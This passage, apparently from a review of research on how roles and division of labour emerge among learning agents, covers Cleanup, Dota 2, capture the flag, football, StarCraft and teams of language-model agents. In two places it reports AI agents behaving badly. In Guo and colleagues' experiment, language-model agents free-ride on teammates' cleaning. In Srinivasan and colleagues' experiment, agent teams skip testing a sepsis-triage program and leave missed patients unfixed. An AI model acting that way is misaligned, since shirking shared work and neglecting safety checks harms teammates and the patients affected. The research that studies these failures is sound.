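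A designer can also have agents share rewards only within teams. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) put six agents into Cleanup and divided them into teams of equal size. Each agent learned from the average reward of its own team. The teams didn't compete directly, but all six agents used the same river and orchard.

On incentives alone, one team of six should do best, because a larger team receives more of the benefit when one of its members cleans. Suppose one agent is cleaning and five are picking. A picker that switches to cleaning gives up 10 apples, and the four remaining pickers each collect 6 more. An agent on its own would therefore lose 10 apples by switching. If one member switched, a team of two pickers would lose 4, a team of three pickers would gain 2, and the team of six would gain $4\times6-10=14$.

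The trained agents did something else. Radke and colleagues ran each arrangement eight times, and these were the most common results:

| Teams | Division of work | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Six agents on their own | Five pickers, one cleaner | Low, because few apples grew |
| Three teams of two | Four pickers, two cleaners | Highest, about equal to two teams of three |
| Two teams of three | Four pickers, two cleaners | Highest, about equal to three teams of two |
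| One team of six | Two pickers, four cleaners | Lower than with two or three teams |

The single team of six solved the problem of the unpaid job, but it assigned too many agents to cleaning. In two of its eight runs, it had three pickers and three cleaners, which was still too few pickers. The best split was four pickers and two cleaners, even when the researchers changed how fast apples grew and how much waste stopped them from growing.

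Three teams of two can't divide two cleaners equally. In the example Radke and colleagues show, both members of one team picked apples while the other two teams supplied a cleaner each. If every picker collected the same number of apples, members of the team without a cleaner would earn twice as much as the others. Two teams of three can each supply one cleaner and two pickers, and their rewards were more equal.

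The same numbered agent might clean in one run and pick apples in another, so Radke and colleagues couldn't simply average each agent's behaviour over the eight runs. The number of cleaners depended on the game and how agents shared rewards, but which agents became cleaners seems to have been random.

### Why a larger team duplicates jobs

In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) examined why sharing rewards among more agents can make a team worse. Sharing helps at first because a cleaner receives part of the reward for any apple a teammate picks. With more teammates, the cleaner gets a reward more often while it cleans, because it is more likely that one of them is picking an apple at that moment.

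But the difficulty of telling who contributed what also grows with the team. An agent in a team of $n$ receives

$$TR=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}R_j$$

where $R_j$ is what member $j$ collects. If the members' rewards vary independently and by similar amounts, an agent's own apples account for only $1/n$ of the variation in its reward. In a team of six, five sixths of the variation comes from teammates. Radke and colleagues prove that the information an agent's reward carries about the team's actions approaches zero as the team grows without limit. The proof doesn't say how large a team has to be before learning suffers, so they tested teams of different sizes.

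In Cleanup, there was only one team on the map. Teams of two and four earned the most, and half of their members cleaned the river while the other half picked apples. In teams of four, one cleaner worked in the upper half of the river and the other in the lower half. Teams of three had two cleaners and one picker. Teams of six had three cleaners, but two of them mostly cleaned the same stretch, which produced few extra apples for the pickers.

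The rewards are weaker evidence than the cleaners' positions. They are averages per member, and the orchard didn't grow with the team, so the average could fall in larger teams even with perfect play. A simpler game with four locations gives the explanation some support, because the researchers could calculate the best possible play. Teams of two earned 66.5 per cent of the maximum, compared with 25.2 per cent for a lone agent. Members of larger teams went too often to the location that made rewards available and not often enough to the one where they could collect them.

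### Paying the cleaner and fining the forager

Players who keep their own rewards may still do a job that earns none if others reward them for it. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a simulated settlement. Each player occupies a square on a grid and chooses one of four roles at every step. Foragers can earn a reward alone, while hunters earn more but need enough other hunters nearby. Cleaners and soldiers earn nothing from their roles. A cleaner stops waste from building up around its neighbours and reducing their rewards, and a soldier protects neighbours from attacks that would take their rewards.

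After choosing roles, players reward or punish their neighbours according to a table of rules. In one version of the game, the rules that emerged required hunters to take 1.45 from a neighbour who foraged and give 0.60 to a neighbour who cleaned. These sanctions only move rewards between players. A player who punishes a neighbour keeps what it takes, and a player with nothing can neither give nor lose anything.

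Suppose hunting pays 6 and a cleaner has eight neighbours who all hunt. If each gives 0.60, the cleaner receives 4.80 and each hunter keeps 5.40. The cleaner would earn more as a hunter if someone else cleaned. But if it switches and nobody replaces it, waste can eventually reduce its reward from 6 to 0. The payments make cleaning worthwhile even for a player whose only goal is its own reward.

Without sanctions, selfish players all became foragers. Nobody cleaned or guarded the settlement. Nobody learned to hunt either, because too many players would have had to try it at the same time. In another game, where herders shared a pasture, selfish players all grazed greedily and soon destroyed the grass. Players who tried to increase their neighbours' rewards did better than selfish players in both games, but groups with sanctions did better still.

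The roles that players learned under sanctions were stable, although players could choose again at every step. Cleaners and soldiers also spread out so that they served different neighbours, unlike the cleaners in Radke and colleagues' team of six, who duplicated each other's work. In some versions of the pasture game, players became "workers" even when workers had no effect on the grass, and they helped just by not grazing.

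Yaman and colleagues required every player to follow the same table, so no one could choose whether to sanction. A search program improved the table by making random changes and keeping those that raised the group's average reward, after a small deduction for each rule. The results show that suitable sanctions can produce a division of labour, but not that selfish players would agree to impose them. A hunter who could opt out would prefer to let the other hunters support the cleaner, which is the original problem again. The search also often failed in two of the pasture's five versions. When the deduction applied, only four of 30 searches in one version and seven of 30 in the other found rules that preserved the grass.

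### Taking turns at the river

Players can also share a badly paid job by rotating it. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), Hughes, Zhu and colleagues had groups of five people play Cleanup for individual rewards. Groups cooperated when players could recognise one another and track who had cleaned, but failed to when everyone was anonymous. The successful groups took turns cleaning, although the game also allowed other solutions, such as giving each player a territory.

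The researchers reproduced this with artificial agents designed to avoid cleaning less than the group average and, to a lesser extent, cleaning more. These agents also took turns when they could identify one another and contributed little when they couldn't. Concern for reputation could therefore explain what people did, though Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that another motive might too.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, compared goals instead of motives. A language model wrote a program that controlled all ten players in Cleanup, while a second model improved the first one's instructions and tools. Some runs aimed for the highest total reward, and others for the highest reward for the worst-off player. The second model added an explicit way to share the burden, usually a rota based on each player's number and the clock, only when the goal was to help the worst-off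 player.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs, aiming for fairness barely reduced the total reward. The total was 3.20 per step when the goal was to maximize it, and 3.16 when the gowas to maximize the worst-off player's reward. Equality, which is 1 when all players earn the same, rose from 0.55 to 0.98. The role of cleaner remained, but the players took turns filling it, like the cooks who traded jobs at half-time. One program controlled all the players, so none could skip a turn, and the result doesn't show that selfish players would keep to a rota.

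Guo and colleagues' main experiment did give language-model agents that choice. Five copies of the same model played five trials on the same map, and each agent saw only its own score. They couldn't talk, and first had to find out which tools removed which kinds of waste. The researchers measured the *effective number of cleaners*,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the team's cleaning. It is 5 if all five clean equally and 1 if a single agent does everything.

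This number fell over the trials for nearly every model. A fall can mean that some agents specialised in cleaning or that others stopped contributing, so Guo and colleagues also looked at the total amount of cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and earning at a high level, which suggests specialisation. Teams of four other models, including GPT-6 Sol, cleaned less in later trials and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

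When five different models played together, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning and earned far less than it had among copies of itself. The models that cleaned least gained most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any team of identical models except the all-Claude team, so its division of labour worked well for every model but Claude. These comparisons are tentative because they rest on only three maps.

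### Small language models that learn to divide the work

A shared reward removes the conflict over who cleans, but identical agents still have to take different jobs. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) tested this with language models small enough to train on one graphics processor. They used the seven-player version of Cleanup from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent test games. They rewarded every agent for the total number of apples the team ate.

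All seven agents used the same language model, whose weights stayed fixed, but each had its own *adapter*, a small set of additional weights that changed during training. At each decision, a program listed what the agent could do, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt. The model picked one item, and another program worked out the necessary moves.

Without any role labels, the agents divided into three eaters, three cleaners and one that hardly moved. The eaters collected about 57 to 60 apples each, and the cleaners collected none. The total of more than 170 is well above the team's average of 93 apples per episode in the main evaluation, so the counts must cover more than one episode or come from an unusually good one. Mao and Perrault checked this division of roles in only one training run, although teams also learned to collect apples in other runs and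 with three other small models.

They then changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives averages over 20 test episodes:

| Version | Apples in Cleanup | Soups in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Menu, separate adapters | 93.3 | 6.8 |
| Menu, one shared adapter | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Free-form actions, separate adapters | 59.7 | 0 |
| Basic moves, separate adapters | 0 | 0 |
| Menu, no training | 0 | 0.2 |

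When all seven agents shared one adapter, they behaved alike in Cleanup. The team occasionally did well during training, but soon went back to neglecting one of the jobs. Mao and Perrault's example prompts tell each agent its number, so this result fits the earlier finding that labels often aren't enough to make agents with shared weights specialise.

In the free-form version, agents wrote out an action and its target instead of picking from a menu. The kinds of action and the separate adapters stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the menu. All seven agents ate apples, and the one that ate most changed from episode to episode. Some must also have cleaned, since apples grew, but they didn't settle into lasting roles, so separate adapters were not enough to produce stable cleaners and eaters.

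However, the menu both gives the model a short list of actions and leaves out those that are currently impossible. Mao and Perrault think the restricted choice helped each agent commit to a role, but the free-form version removed both features. Testing a menu that included impossible actions would show which feature matters. Each version in the table also comes from a single training run, and the free-form team's results varied by almost as much as their average.

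The same method produced little cooperation in an Overcooked kitchen where each cook could make soup alone. One cook used about 69 per cent of its choices to load onions and also did the later steps, while the other chose to wait 72 per cent of the time. They never passed anything to each other. When Mao and Perrault tested them separately, one delivered four soups and the other delivered two, so both had learned the whole job. Together they averaged 6.8, which suggests that the cook who mostly waited still contributed.

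In another kitchen, each cook could reach only one side. One side had the ingredients, and the other had the pots and the serving window, so the floor plan determined both the jobs and who did them. Neither cook could deliver soup alone, but the trained cooks delivered 7.6 soups on average by passing onions across a counter.

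## Roles among agents trained to play Dota 2, StarCraft, capture the flag and football

In the divided kitchen, the floor plan determined each cook's job. The origin of roles is harder to trace in longer games such as Dota 2, because the agents' designers also choose rewards, write scripts and design practice exercises. Three teams of agents trained between 2018 and 2021 became the standard examples of machine teamwork. In each team, the designers built in some of the division of labour and the agents learned the rest.

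### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the team's ten months of training through self-play. Copies of one network controlled the five heroes, and each copy received an input showing which hero it controlled. Tessera and colleagues found that such labels often help a shared network little, but in this case the labelled heroes also had different abilities.

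The agents didn't choose their heroes. In training games, a program drew both teams at random from a pool of 17. In the matches against OG, a drafting program used the network's own estimate of its chance of winning. At the start of a match, this estimate depended mainly on the two line-ups, of which there are

$$\binom{17}{5}\binom{12}{5}=6188\times 792=4{,}900{,}896$$

There were few enough combinations of heroes for the program to calculate the estimate for all of them in advance. It then picked the hero that would leave its team best off if the opponents also chose well. It had no rule requiring a carry or a support, so any balance in its teams came from what the network had learned about winning.

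Scripts took several other decisions away from the agents:

| Decision | What determined it against OG |
|---|---|
| Which heroes to play | The drafting program |
| Which abilities to improve | A fixed schedule for each hero |
| Which lasting items to buy | A fixed list for each hero |
| Who buys items for the whole team | A script, based on the network's prediction of who would end up poorest |
| Where to go, whom to fight and who takes the gold | The network |

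The fourth row mixes design with learning. In human teams, the poorest heroes usually buy the wards, and the script copied this habit. But which hero ended up poorest depended on how the agents had learned to share the gold.

Berner and colleagues also made the heroes spread out. At one stage, all five preferred to go down a single lane together and fight whoever they met, which worked well in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The researchers therefore assigned each hero a random set of lanes in each training game and deducted 0.15 points for every second it spent elsewhere. Before other adjustments to the reward, the penalty for 33 seconds in the wrong lane was about as large as the reward for winning.

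The lane assignment was a designed role, though a hero's lanes changed from game to game. When Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without the assignments, they found little benefit from them. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still lists lane assignments among the collaboration problems that OpenAI Five addressed effectively. The training comparison measured how well the agents played, so it doesn't show whether heroes without assignments spread out as much.

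### Team spirit and the carry's gold

Most of OpenAI Five's rewards went first to the hero that earned them. A setting called *team spirit*, written $\tau$, then determined how much the five heroes shared. If hero $i$ earned $\rho_i$ and the team's average was $\bar\rho$, the hero received

$$r_i=(1-\tau)\rho_i+\tau\bar\rho$$

The setting $\tau$ controlled how much the five heroes shared their rewards. At $\tau=0$ each hero kept its own reward, and at $\tau=1$ all five received the same. Berner and colleagues raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 during training. They started low because an agent with a mostly individual reward can more easily tell which of its actions helped. In a small test, fully individual rewards worked best at the very beginning, but $\tau$ values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon did better.

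Suppose a support can take 100 gold, which was worth 0.6 points, or leave it to the carry. If we ignore other rewards, at $\tau=0.3$ the support receives 0.456 points for taking the gold and 0.036 for leaving it. At $\tau=1$ it receives 0.12 either way. Setting $\tau$ to 1 therefore removes the support's reason to compete for gold, but it doesn't favour giving the gold to the carry. The agents would learn to do that only if it brought the team more reward later.

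Early in training, the Dota 2 agents preferred large fights to collecting resources. As they improved, they began to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes, as human teams do. No reward singled out particular heroes, so this is a good candidate for a learned role. But team spirit, the setting that controls how much teammates share rewards, rose during the same months and may have made the change possible. The item lists may also have contributed, because people had designed them carefully, and a hero with a list of powerful weapons benefits more from extra gold.

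The agents followed human practice less closely in where they played. People usually keep a hero in one area of the map and reassign it occasionally, whereas OpenAI Five moved heroes back and forth much more often. These descriptions come from human players' comments, and Berner and colleagues say the style is difficult to analyse rigorously. Their more precise evidence comes from small additional networks that predicted whether each hero would soon help to destroy a particular building. In the first match against OG, these networks sometimes predicted that all five heroes would take part and sometimes left out one or two, who were busy elsewhere. This shows that the heroes divided the work at that moment, but not whether the same ones usually stayed away.

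### Capture the flag

In capture the flag, each team tries to take the flag from the other's base and bring it home. A player who tags an opponent sends them back to their own base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play a two-against-two version in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each agent had its own network and saw only the picture on its screen. For every training game, a program selected four agents of similar skill, divided them into teams at random and usually generated a new map. Nobody assigned attackers or defenders, and agents had no regular partner to divide roles with.

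To find recurring behaviour, the researchers cut recordings of play into two-second clips of 30 steps each. They described every step by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent was in its own base or could see its teammate. One program compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and another sorted the clips into 32 groups. Many groups matched recognisable tactics, including defending the home base, following a teammate and waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear.

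Agents very commonly followed a teammate midway through the 450,000 training games, then mostly stopped, while home defence became more frequent again towards the end. Only agents whose networks processed events at two speeds learned to wait in the opponents' base. An agent's design can therefore affect which tactics it learns, even if the designer doesn't specify them.

These groups were based on what the agents did. Jaderberg and colleagues separately examined the agents' networks by testing whether simple classifiers could read 200 facts about the game from their internal activity. They found a single artificial neuron that was active when the agent's teammate held the flag and inactive otherwise. An agent could use this information to escort the teammate, but having it doesn't show that the agent's role was to escort.

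The frequencies of the tactics don't establish complementary roles either. Suppose two teammates spend an average of 20 per cent of their time on home defence. One might defend for 40 per cent of the match while the other never does, or both might defend at the same time. If each defended 20 per cent of the time without regard to the other, exactly one would be defending $2\times0.2\times0.8=32$ per cent of the time. A clearly higher figure would be evidence that teammates divided the work. The published frequencies are averages over players and games, so they don't provide this figure, but it could be calculated from the clips.

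The agents' rewards also changed while they learned. The researchers decided which of thirteen events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged, earned points and which earned penalties, but set the initial amounts at random. Agents that lost too often copied the network and rewards of better ones, and the copied rewards were occasionally raised or lowered by 20 per cent. Later in training, the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag had doubled, and home defence became more common as the penalty grew. The larger penalty probably encouraged defending. It seems to have grown because agents with a larger penalty won more, not because anyone had decided that a team needed a defender.

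### Humanoid football

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained agents that also had to control a human-like body with 56 joint movements. The agents first learned to move by imitating recordings of people. They then practised four drills, such as dribbling and shooting, before playing two against two for the equivalent of six weeks.

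Teammates were copies of the same network, without assigned roles or player numbers. They could still divide the work by a rule such as "go for the ball if you are nearer", but with it they would often swap jobs.

The researchers measured division of labour as the share of time that exactly one player on a team was within two metres of the ball. This share fell during the first day of training (about 1.5 billion steps), as the players learned to run and both chased the ball. It then rose to more than 0.85 after 80 billion steps. One player usually went for the ball, while the other often ran upfield, expecting a pass.

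As with home defence, if two players were equally likely to be near the ball, independently of each other, exactly one would be near it at most half the time. The final value of 0.85 therefore means that the players keep out of each other's way or spend their time in different places. But the measure can't distinguish a permanent striker from two players who take turns, so it is evidence that the players divide the roles between them, but not that each player keeps the same role.

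Other measures suggest that the players did respond to each other. Liu and colleagues changed the position of one object at the start of a match and calculated how much a player's action probabilities changed. After five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate, but by the end of training it had less than five times as much. In a short test that favoured passing, the player with the ball kicked towards the teammate's side 60 per cent of the time, up from less than half early in training. In ordinary play, 6 per cent of touches were passes.

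Liu and colleagues attribute this coordination to competition, because their rewards did not directly encourage good positioning for a pass. Still, one reward may have encouraged the split around the ball. Besides goals, the agents earned points for moving towards the ball and for making it travel towards the opponents' goal. They describe the first as a simple reward that doesn't directly encourage coordination, but they label it "closest-velocity-to-ball" in a chart of the agents' expected rewards. If only the player closest to the ball earned it, its teammate had less reason to chase, and the reward itself favoured having one chaser.

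Some agents also received extra rewards meant to encourage teamwork, for kicking towards a teammate and for spreading out over the pitch. They played worse overall than agents without these rewards. Most measures of their behaviour hardly changed, but the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30 per cent more slowly. Competition and simple rewards were thus enough to produce passing and spacing.

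### StarCraft agents without unit types

Work since these three systems has investigated how little guidance a team needs. Mao and Perrault's language models divided into eaters and cleaners when the only reward was the team's total number of apples. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues went further. They gave agents in SMAX, a simplified StarCraft benchmark, the single goal of reducing the enemies' total health to zero, with no points for damage or survival.

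The method learns which actions tend to lead to which later situations, including situations that were not the goal. The agents can therefore learn even from a battle that ends with the enemies only half defeated. On five maps, the method reached win rates between 84 and 100 per cent. Two standard methods rewarded only for winning never won on four of those maps.

One of these maps gives each side two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. The agents first fled to the edge of the map and died there. Later they stood still and shot at approaching enemies. After 4 million steps, they had learned to retreat between attacks and to concentrate on one target, and by 8 million they fought differently depending on their unit type. All five agents shared one network, whose input included each agent's unit type and its teammates' types.

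To test whether the agents used this information, Nimonkar and colleagues hid either an agent's own unit type or all unit types. Hiding only the agent's own type reduced the win rate much less. With all types hidden, the team never won on the map with Stalkers and Zealots. Performance also fell in the other two settings, in which teams of five or ten had random unit types.

The researchers conclude that teammates' types matter more than an agent's own type. The map with Stalkers and Zealots is weak evidence for this, because an agent there can work out its own type from its teammates' types. When all teammates are in sight, a Stalker sees one Stalker and three Zealots, while a Zealot sees two of each. Hiding an agent's own type therefore removes no information until a teammate dies or moves out of sight. The settings with random teams test the conclusion better, because teammates' types don't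 reveal an agent's own type.

Without the labels, a Stalker could still shoot from a distance and a Zealot still had to come close, but the shared network could no longer tell which unit it was controlling. StarCraft's designers had made two kinds of fighting possible, and the network had learned to match its behaviour to the kind of unit. A designed difference can thus create a role only if the player knows about it or can discover it through experience. These agents had no memory of earlier steps, so they couldn't learn that they were Zealots by trying a long-range attack and seeing it fail.

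The win rate of zero probably exaggerates how much the team needed the labels. Nimonkar and colleagues suggest that the network failed because it was trained on only one combination of types and couldn't handle the altered input. A fairer test would train agents without labels from the beginning. Another useful test would give a Stalker the label of a Zealot. If it walked up to the enemy, its behaviour would depend on the label, but if it kept its distance, it would have to be using another observation, such as its position.

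### How to tell a learned role from a shaped one

Researchers call extra rewards for intermediate steps *shaping*. To test whether shaping produced a role, they can remove the reward they suspect and measure the role again. Berner and colleagues removed the lane penalty but did not record where the heroes went, so their experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have spread out without it.

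Removing all the shaping at once is less informative, because the agents may then fail for other reasons. When Liu and colleagues rewarded their players only for goals, the players learned to score but moved slowly and couldn't get up after a fall, so they could hardly develop teamwork. Berner and colleagues' agents still learned to beat a hand-written program when their rewards depended only on winning or losing. They seemed to coordinate fights late in the match but played the opening less well. Teams usually divide up the lanes in the opening, so the result doesn't show whether the agents would have learned to do so from these rewards alone.

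A better test would keep the reward that teaches basic skills but remove its bias towards dividing the work. In humanoid football, both teammates could earn points for running towards the ball, whichever of them was nearer. If one still learned to stay away, the reward couldn't explain it, and the benefit to the team would have to outweigh the points that player gave up.

OpenAI Five's random line-ups offer another test. The same hero played alongside many different teammates, so researchers could compare its share of the gold in each team. If Sniper always took the largest share, its role as carry would probably follow from its abilities or item list. If Sniper took the most gold in some teams but left it to a stronger hero in others, the agents would be choosing a carry according to who was available.

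Repeating the training can separate what a game requires from what agents happened to settle on. If several runs produce the same jobs but different players fill them, the game or the rewards probably determine the jobs, while chance determines who does them. If the jobs differ between runs and the teams do equally well, the division is a convention. Berner and colleagues trained a second team, called Rerun, which won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final version of the first. But Rerun learned with the same kinds of rewards and scripts, so any roles the two teams shared could have come from those as easily as from Dota 2.

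## Teams of language-model agents with assigned and self-chosen roles

Teams of language models make it easier to test where roles come from, because each role is usually a few sentences of text. Before each turn, a program sends the model a *prompt*, a text that contains the task, a record of what has happened so far and often a job description, such as "You are the Reviewer". One model typically plays every member of the team, so the agents differ only in their prompts. An experimenter can delete the job descriptions and see whether the agents still divide the work.

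A role given by instruction is a designed role, but it is less binding than a compulsory class. Game software can stop an archer from healing, but a model told only to plan can still write out the whole solution. A job title alone may do very little. In one experiment in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), GPT-4o-mini performed nearly the same on data-science tasks with every professional title it was given, and no better than with no title. Giving the role its own tool helped only when the tool constrained how the agent worked.

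### Deleting the job descriptions

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful deletion test. Its teams had up to six cycles to solve each maths problem. In each cycle, a Planner broke the problem into steps, an Executor worked through them and a Reviewer criticised the answer. If the Reviewer approved the answer, a program submitted it to an evaluator that had the correct solution. The evaluator returned a pass, which ended the attempt, or a fail with a hint.

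In the version without roles, the researchers gave all three agents the same prompt, which described each as one of three agents solving the problem together and requested its current best answer. They then counted how often all three agents gave their own final answer in the first cycle, which would mean that the team was three solvers working one after another.

On a set of competition problems, this happened in at most 12.0 per cent of first cycles for any of three models when the agents had job descriptions, and in at least 84.6 per cent when they did not. Most of the change came from the Planner, whose job description had forbidden it to give an answer. The change is also partly due to the new prompt, which asked every agent for an answer.

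The instructions therefore created a division of labour, but it didn't improve the accuracy of teams' first submitted answers. Accuracy was the same with and without roles for gemma-4 and about the same for Llama 3.3. For gpt-oss, it was five percentage points higher without roles. Since one model played all three agents, a Planner that solved the whole problem was just as capable as the Executor. A maths problem could also count as a single task in Amir and colleagues' theory, which predicts no gain from roles when there is only one task.

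Instructed roles may help more when the work has separable parts. In *ExRole*, teams answering questions that required several facts did better with roles derived from records of earlier teamwork than with handwritten roles, random roles or a shuffled version of the derived roles. The content of the roles therefore mattered, not just their presence.

### A Reviewer that held answers back

Yang and colleagues found that teams without roles were much better at correcting a wrong first answer. With gemma-4 on the competition problems, they corrected 60.9 per cent of their failures, while teams with roles corrected 22.2 per cent. The additional corrections raised final accuracy from 84.6 per cent with roles to 92.1 per cent without them. Teams without roles also recovered more often in the other four combinations of model and problem set, which included college science questions.

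The Reviewer was much of the reason. On problems they first got wrong, gemma-4 teams with roles submitted 1.27 answers on average, compared with 3.20 for teams without roles. In 84 of 316 such cases, the team with roles never submitted anything and so never received a hint. One clause in the Reviewer's prompt forbade approval straight after a fail, but this explained only 19 per cent of its refusals. In later cycles, where the clause did not apply, it still refused 75 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the third agent in a team without roles.

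To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues kept the job descriptions but submitted the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. On 400 problems, recovery rose from 19.8 to 61.3 per cent, which was not detectably different from the rate for the team without roles. They ran this test only once, with one model, but it shows that the Reviewer's role both assigned the work of criticising and gave one agent control over when the whole team could learn from its mistakes.

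A strict Reviewer would be more useful if each evaluation cost money or the evaluator made mistakes. Here the evaluator had the correct answer and the team could use it for free, which favours teams that submit often.

The study also shows how a deletion test can mislead. The job descriptions included the space for the evaluator's hints, so deleting the descriptions also removed the hints. When the researchers didn't restore the hints elsewhere, gemma-4 teams without roles mostly repeated their first answer and recovered only 5.1 per cent of the time. A comparison with these teams would have made it seem that the roles helped teams recover.

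Yang and colleagues then did the opposite and enforced the roles. The Planner had to fill in a form with no field for a final answer, much as a player in a compulsory class has no button for another class's abilities. The Planner could still do all the calculations in its plan, however, so a judge model classified 7 to 19 per cent of first cycles as having no real division of labour. Between 8 and 17 per cent of attempts never finished because agents kept breaking the required output format. Overall accuracy fell slightly for gemma-4 and didn't change significantly for the other two models.

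### A job that nobody had

A team can also leave out a necessary job when it divides its work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.

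No program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while discharging one cost $500. Even catching 27 cases without treating anyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to favour, and the researchers used the share of cases caught as the safety score.

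With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's safety score was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and at most 5 for the remaining two. Another model read the transcripts to find out why. Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data and to notice that it missed patients. When they noticed, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Each coder was responsible for one part of the program, with nobody assigned to check how the whole program affected patients.

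Srinivasan and colleagues then had the manager name one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file. Across the five models, teams with a lead scored about 26 points higher on safety than ordinary teams. In a statistical analysis, this gain came mostly from more testing and from discovering and fixing more problems. Neither telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety nor having the agents review one another's work closed the gap. In the human number-guessing game, members of large groups similarly stopped reacting because they expected someone else to.

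The safety lead was less reliable with two of the five models. Combining the lead with a written safety specification from the manager gave the most consistent results and raised the score by 32 points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the lead and the specification each helped inconsistently alone but more reliably together. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of Claude Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's.

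All the agents were Claude models. Because the two goals conflicted, a higher safety score meant a higher cost. The new role changed which goal the team favoured but didn't necessarily improve its program.

### Choosing a role after seeing the others' work

Agents can also choose their own roles. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared four main ways of organising this. The tasks resembled office work, such as reviewing the security of a software interface or resolving a conflict between a company's lawyers and its finance chief. In the first comparison, eight GPT-4.1-mini agents worked on the two hardest levels of task:

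| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What an agent knows when it starts work | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for everyone | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent, in a fixed order | The finished work of earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All agents at the same time, after announcing their intentions | Everyone's intentions | 0.510 |
| Shared | All agents at the same time | The roles agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

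The Sequential protocol scored 44 per cent higher than Shared, the most autonomous protocol. In a separate comparison with 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, it scored 14 per cent higher than Coordinator. Dochkina concludes that agents do best when someone else fixes the order and they choose their own roles.

Identical players who pick jobs at the same time often leave some uncovered, but they can cover every job if they pick in turn and see the earlier choices. As expected, Dochkina found that agents duplicated one another's roles under Shared.

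But the Sequential protocol also lets each agent read the finished work of those before it, while agents under Coordinator work in parallel. Its advantage over Coordinator could come mostly from building on earlier work rather than from who chose the roles. A test in which agents work in a fixed order with assigned roles would separate the two explanations.

Dochkina also reports that weaker models do worse when they choose their own roles. In a different experiment with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5 per cent higher with free choice than with fixed roles, while GLM-5 scored 9.6 per cent lower. Dochkina attributes this difference to a threshold of ability below which agents can't organise themselves. Yet GLM-5 scored 12 per cent higher under Sequential than under Coordinator, and in that comparison Dochkina counts it among the strong models. GLM-5 may have been able to choose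 a role as long as it could see what the other agents had done.

The self-chosen roles hardly lasted. Dochkina's index of role stability was close to zero, and eight agents used 5,006 different role names across the experiments. In one set of ten tasks, 16 agents used 115 names. Some of this variety may be only in the wording, because "security architect" and "security design lead" would count as two roles even if the agents did identical work. The tasks also changed, so keeping the same role would often have made no sense.

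In other experiments, the same index ranged from 0.750 with four agents to 0.906 with 64. The agents in these experiments had skill profiles that developed over time, and the system assigned them subtasks according to their skills. Doing a job made an agent better qualified to receive it again, so agents stayed in their roles because of the system's record of each agent's skills.

Another language model graded all the solutions for accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may give longer answers higher grades, and nobody compared the grades with human ones. The tasks were also synthetic, so the percentages are weak evidence of how these protocols would perform in a team game with a definite score.

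### Ten agents guess a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play the game in which students' numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the size of their group, and they learned only whether their total was too high or too low.

Identical agents do badly at this game. If all ten enter the same number, the total is always a multiple of ten. With a target of 64, they would alternate for ever between 60 and 70. They can succeed if four enter 7 and six enter 6, but this doesn't require lasting roles. If each agent independently entered 7 with probability 0.4, exactly four would do so with probability

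$$\binom{10}{4}\,0.4^4\,0.6^6\approx 0.25$$

so the group would need about four rounds on average.

Riedl tested three prompts on 200 groups each. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a description of a person, such as a quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and added an instruction to consider what others might guess and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

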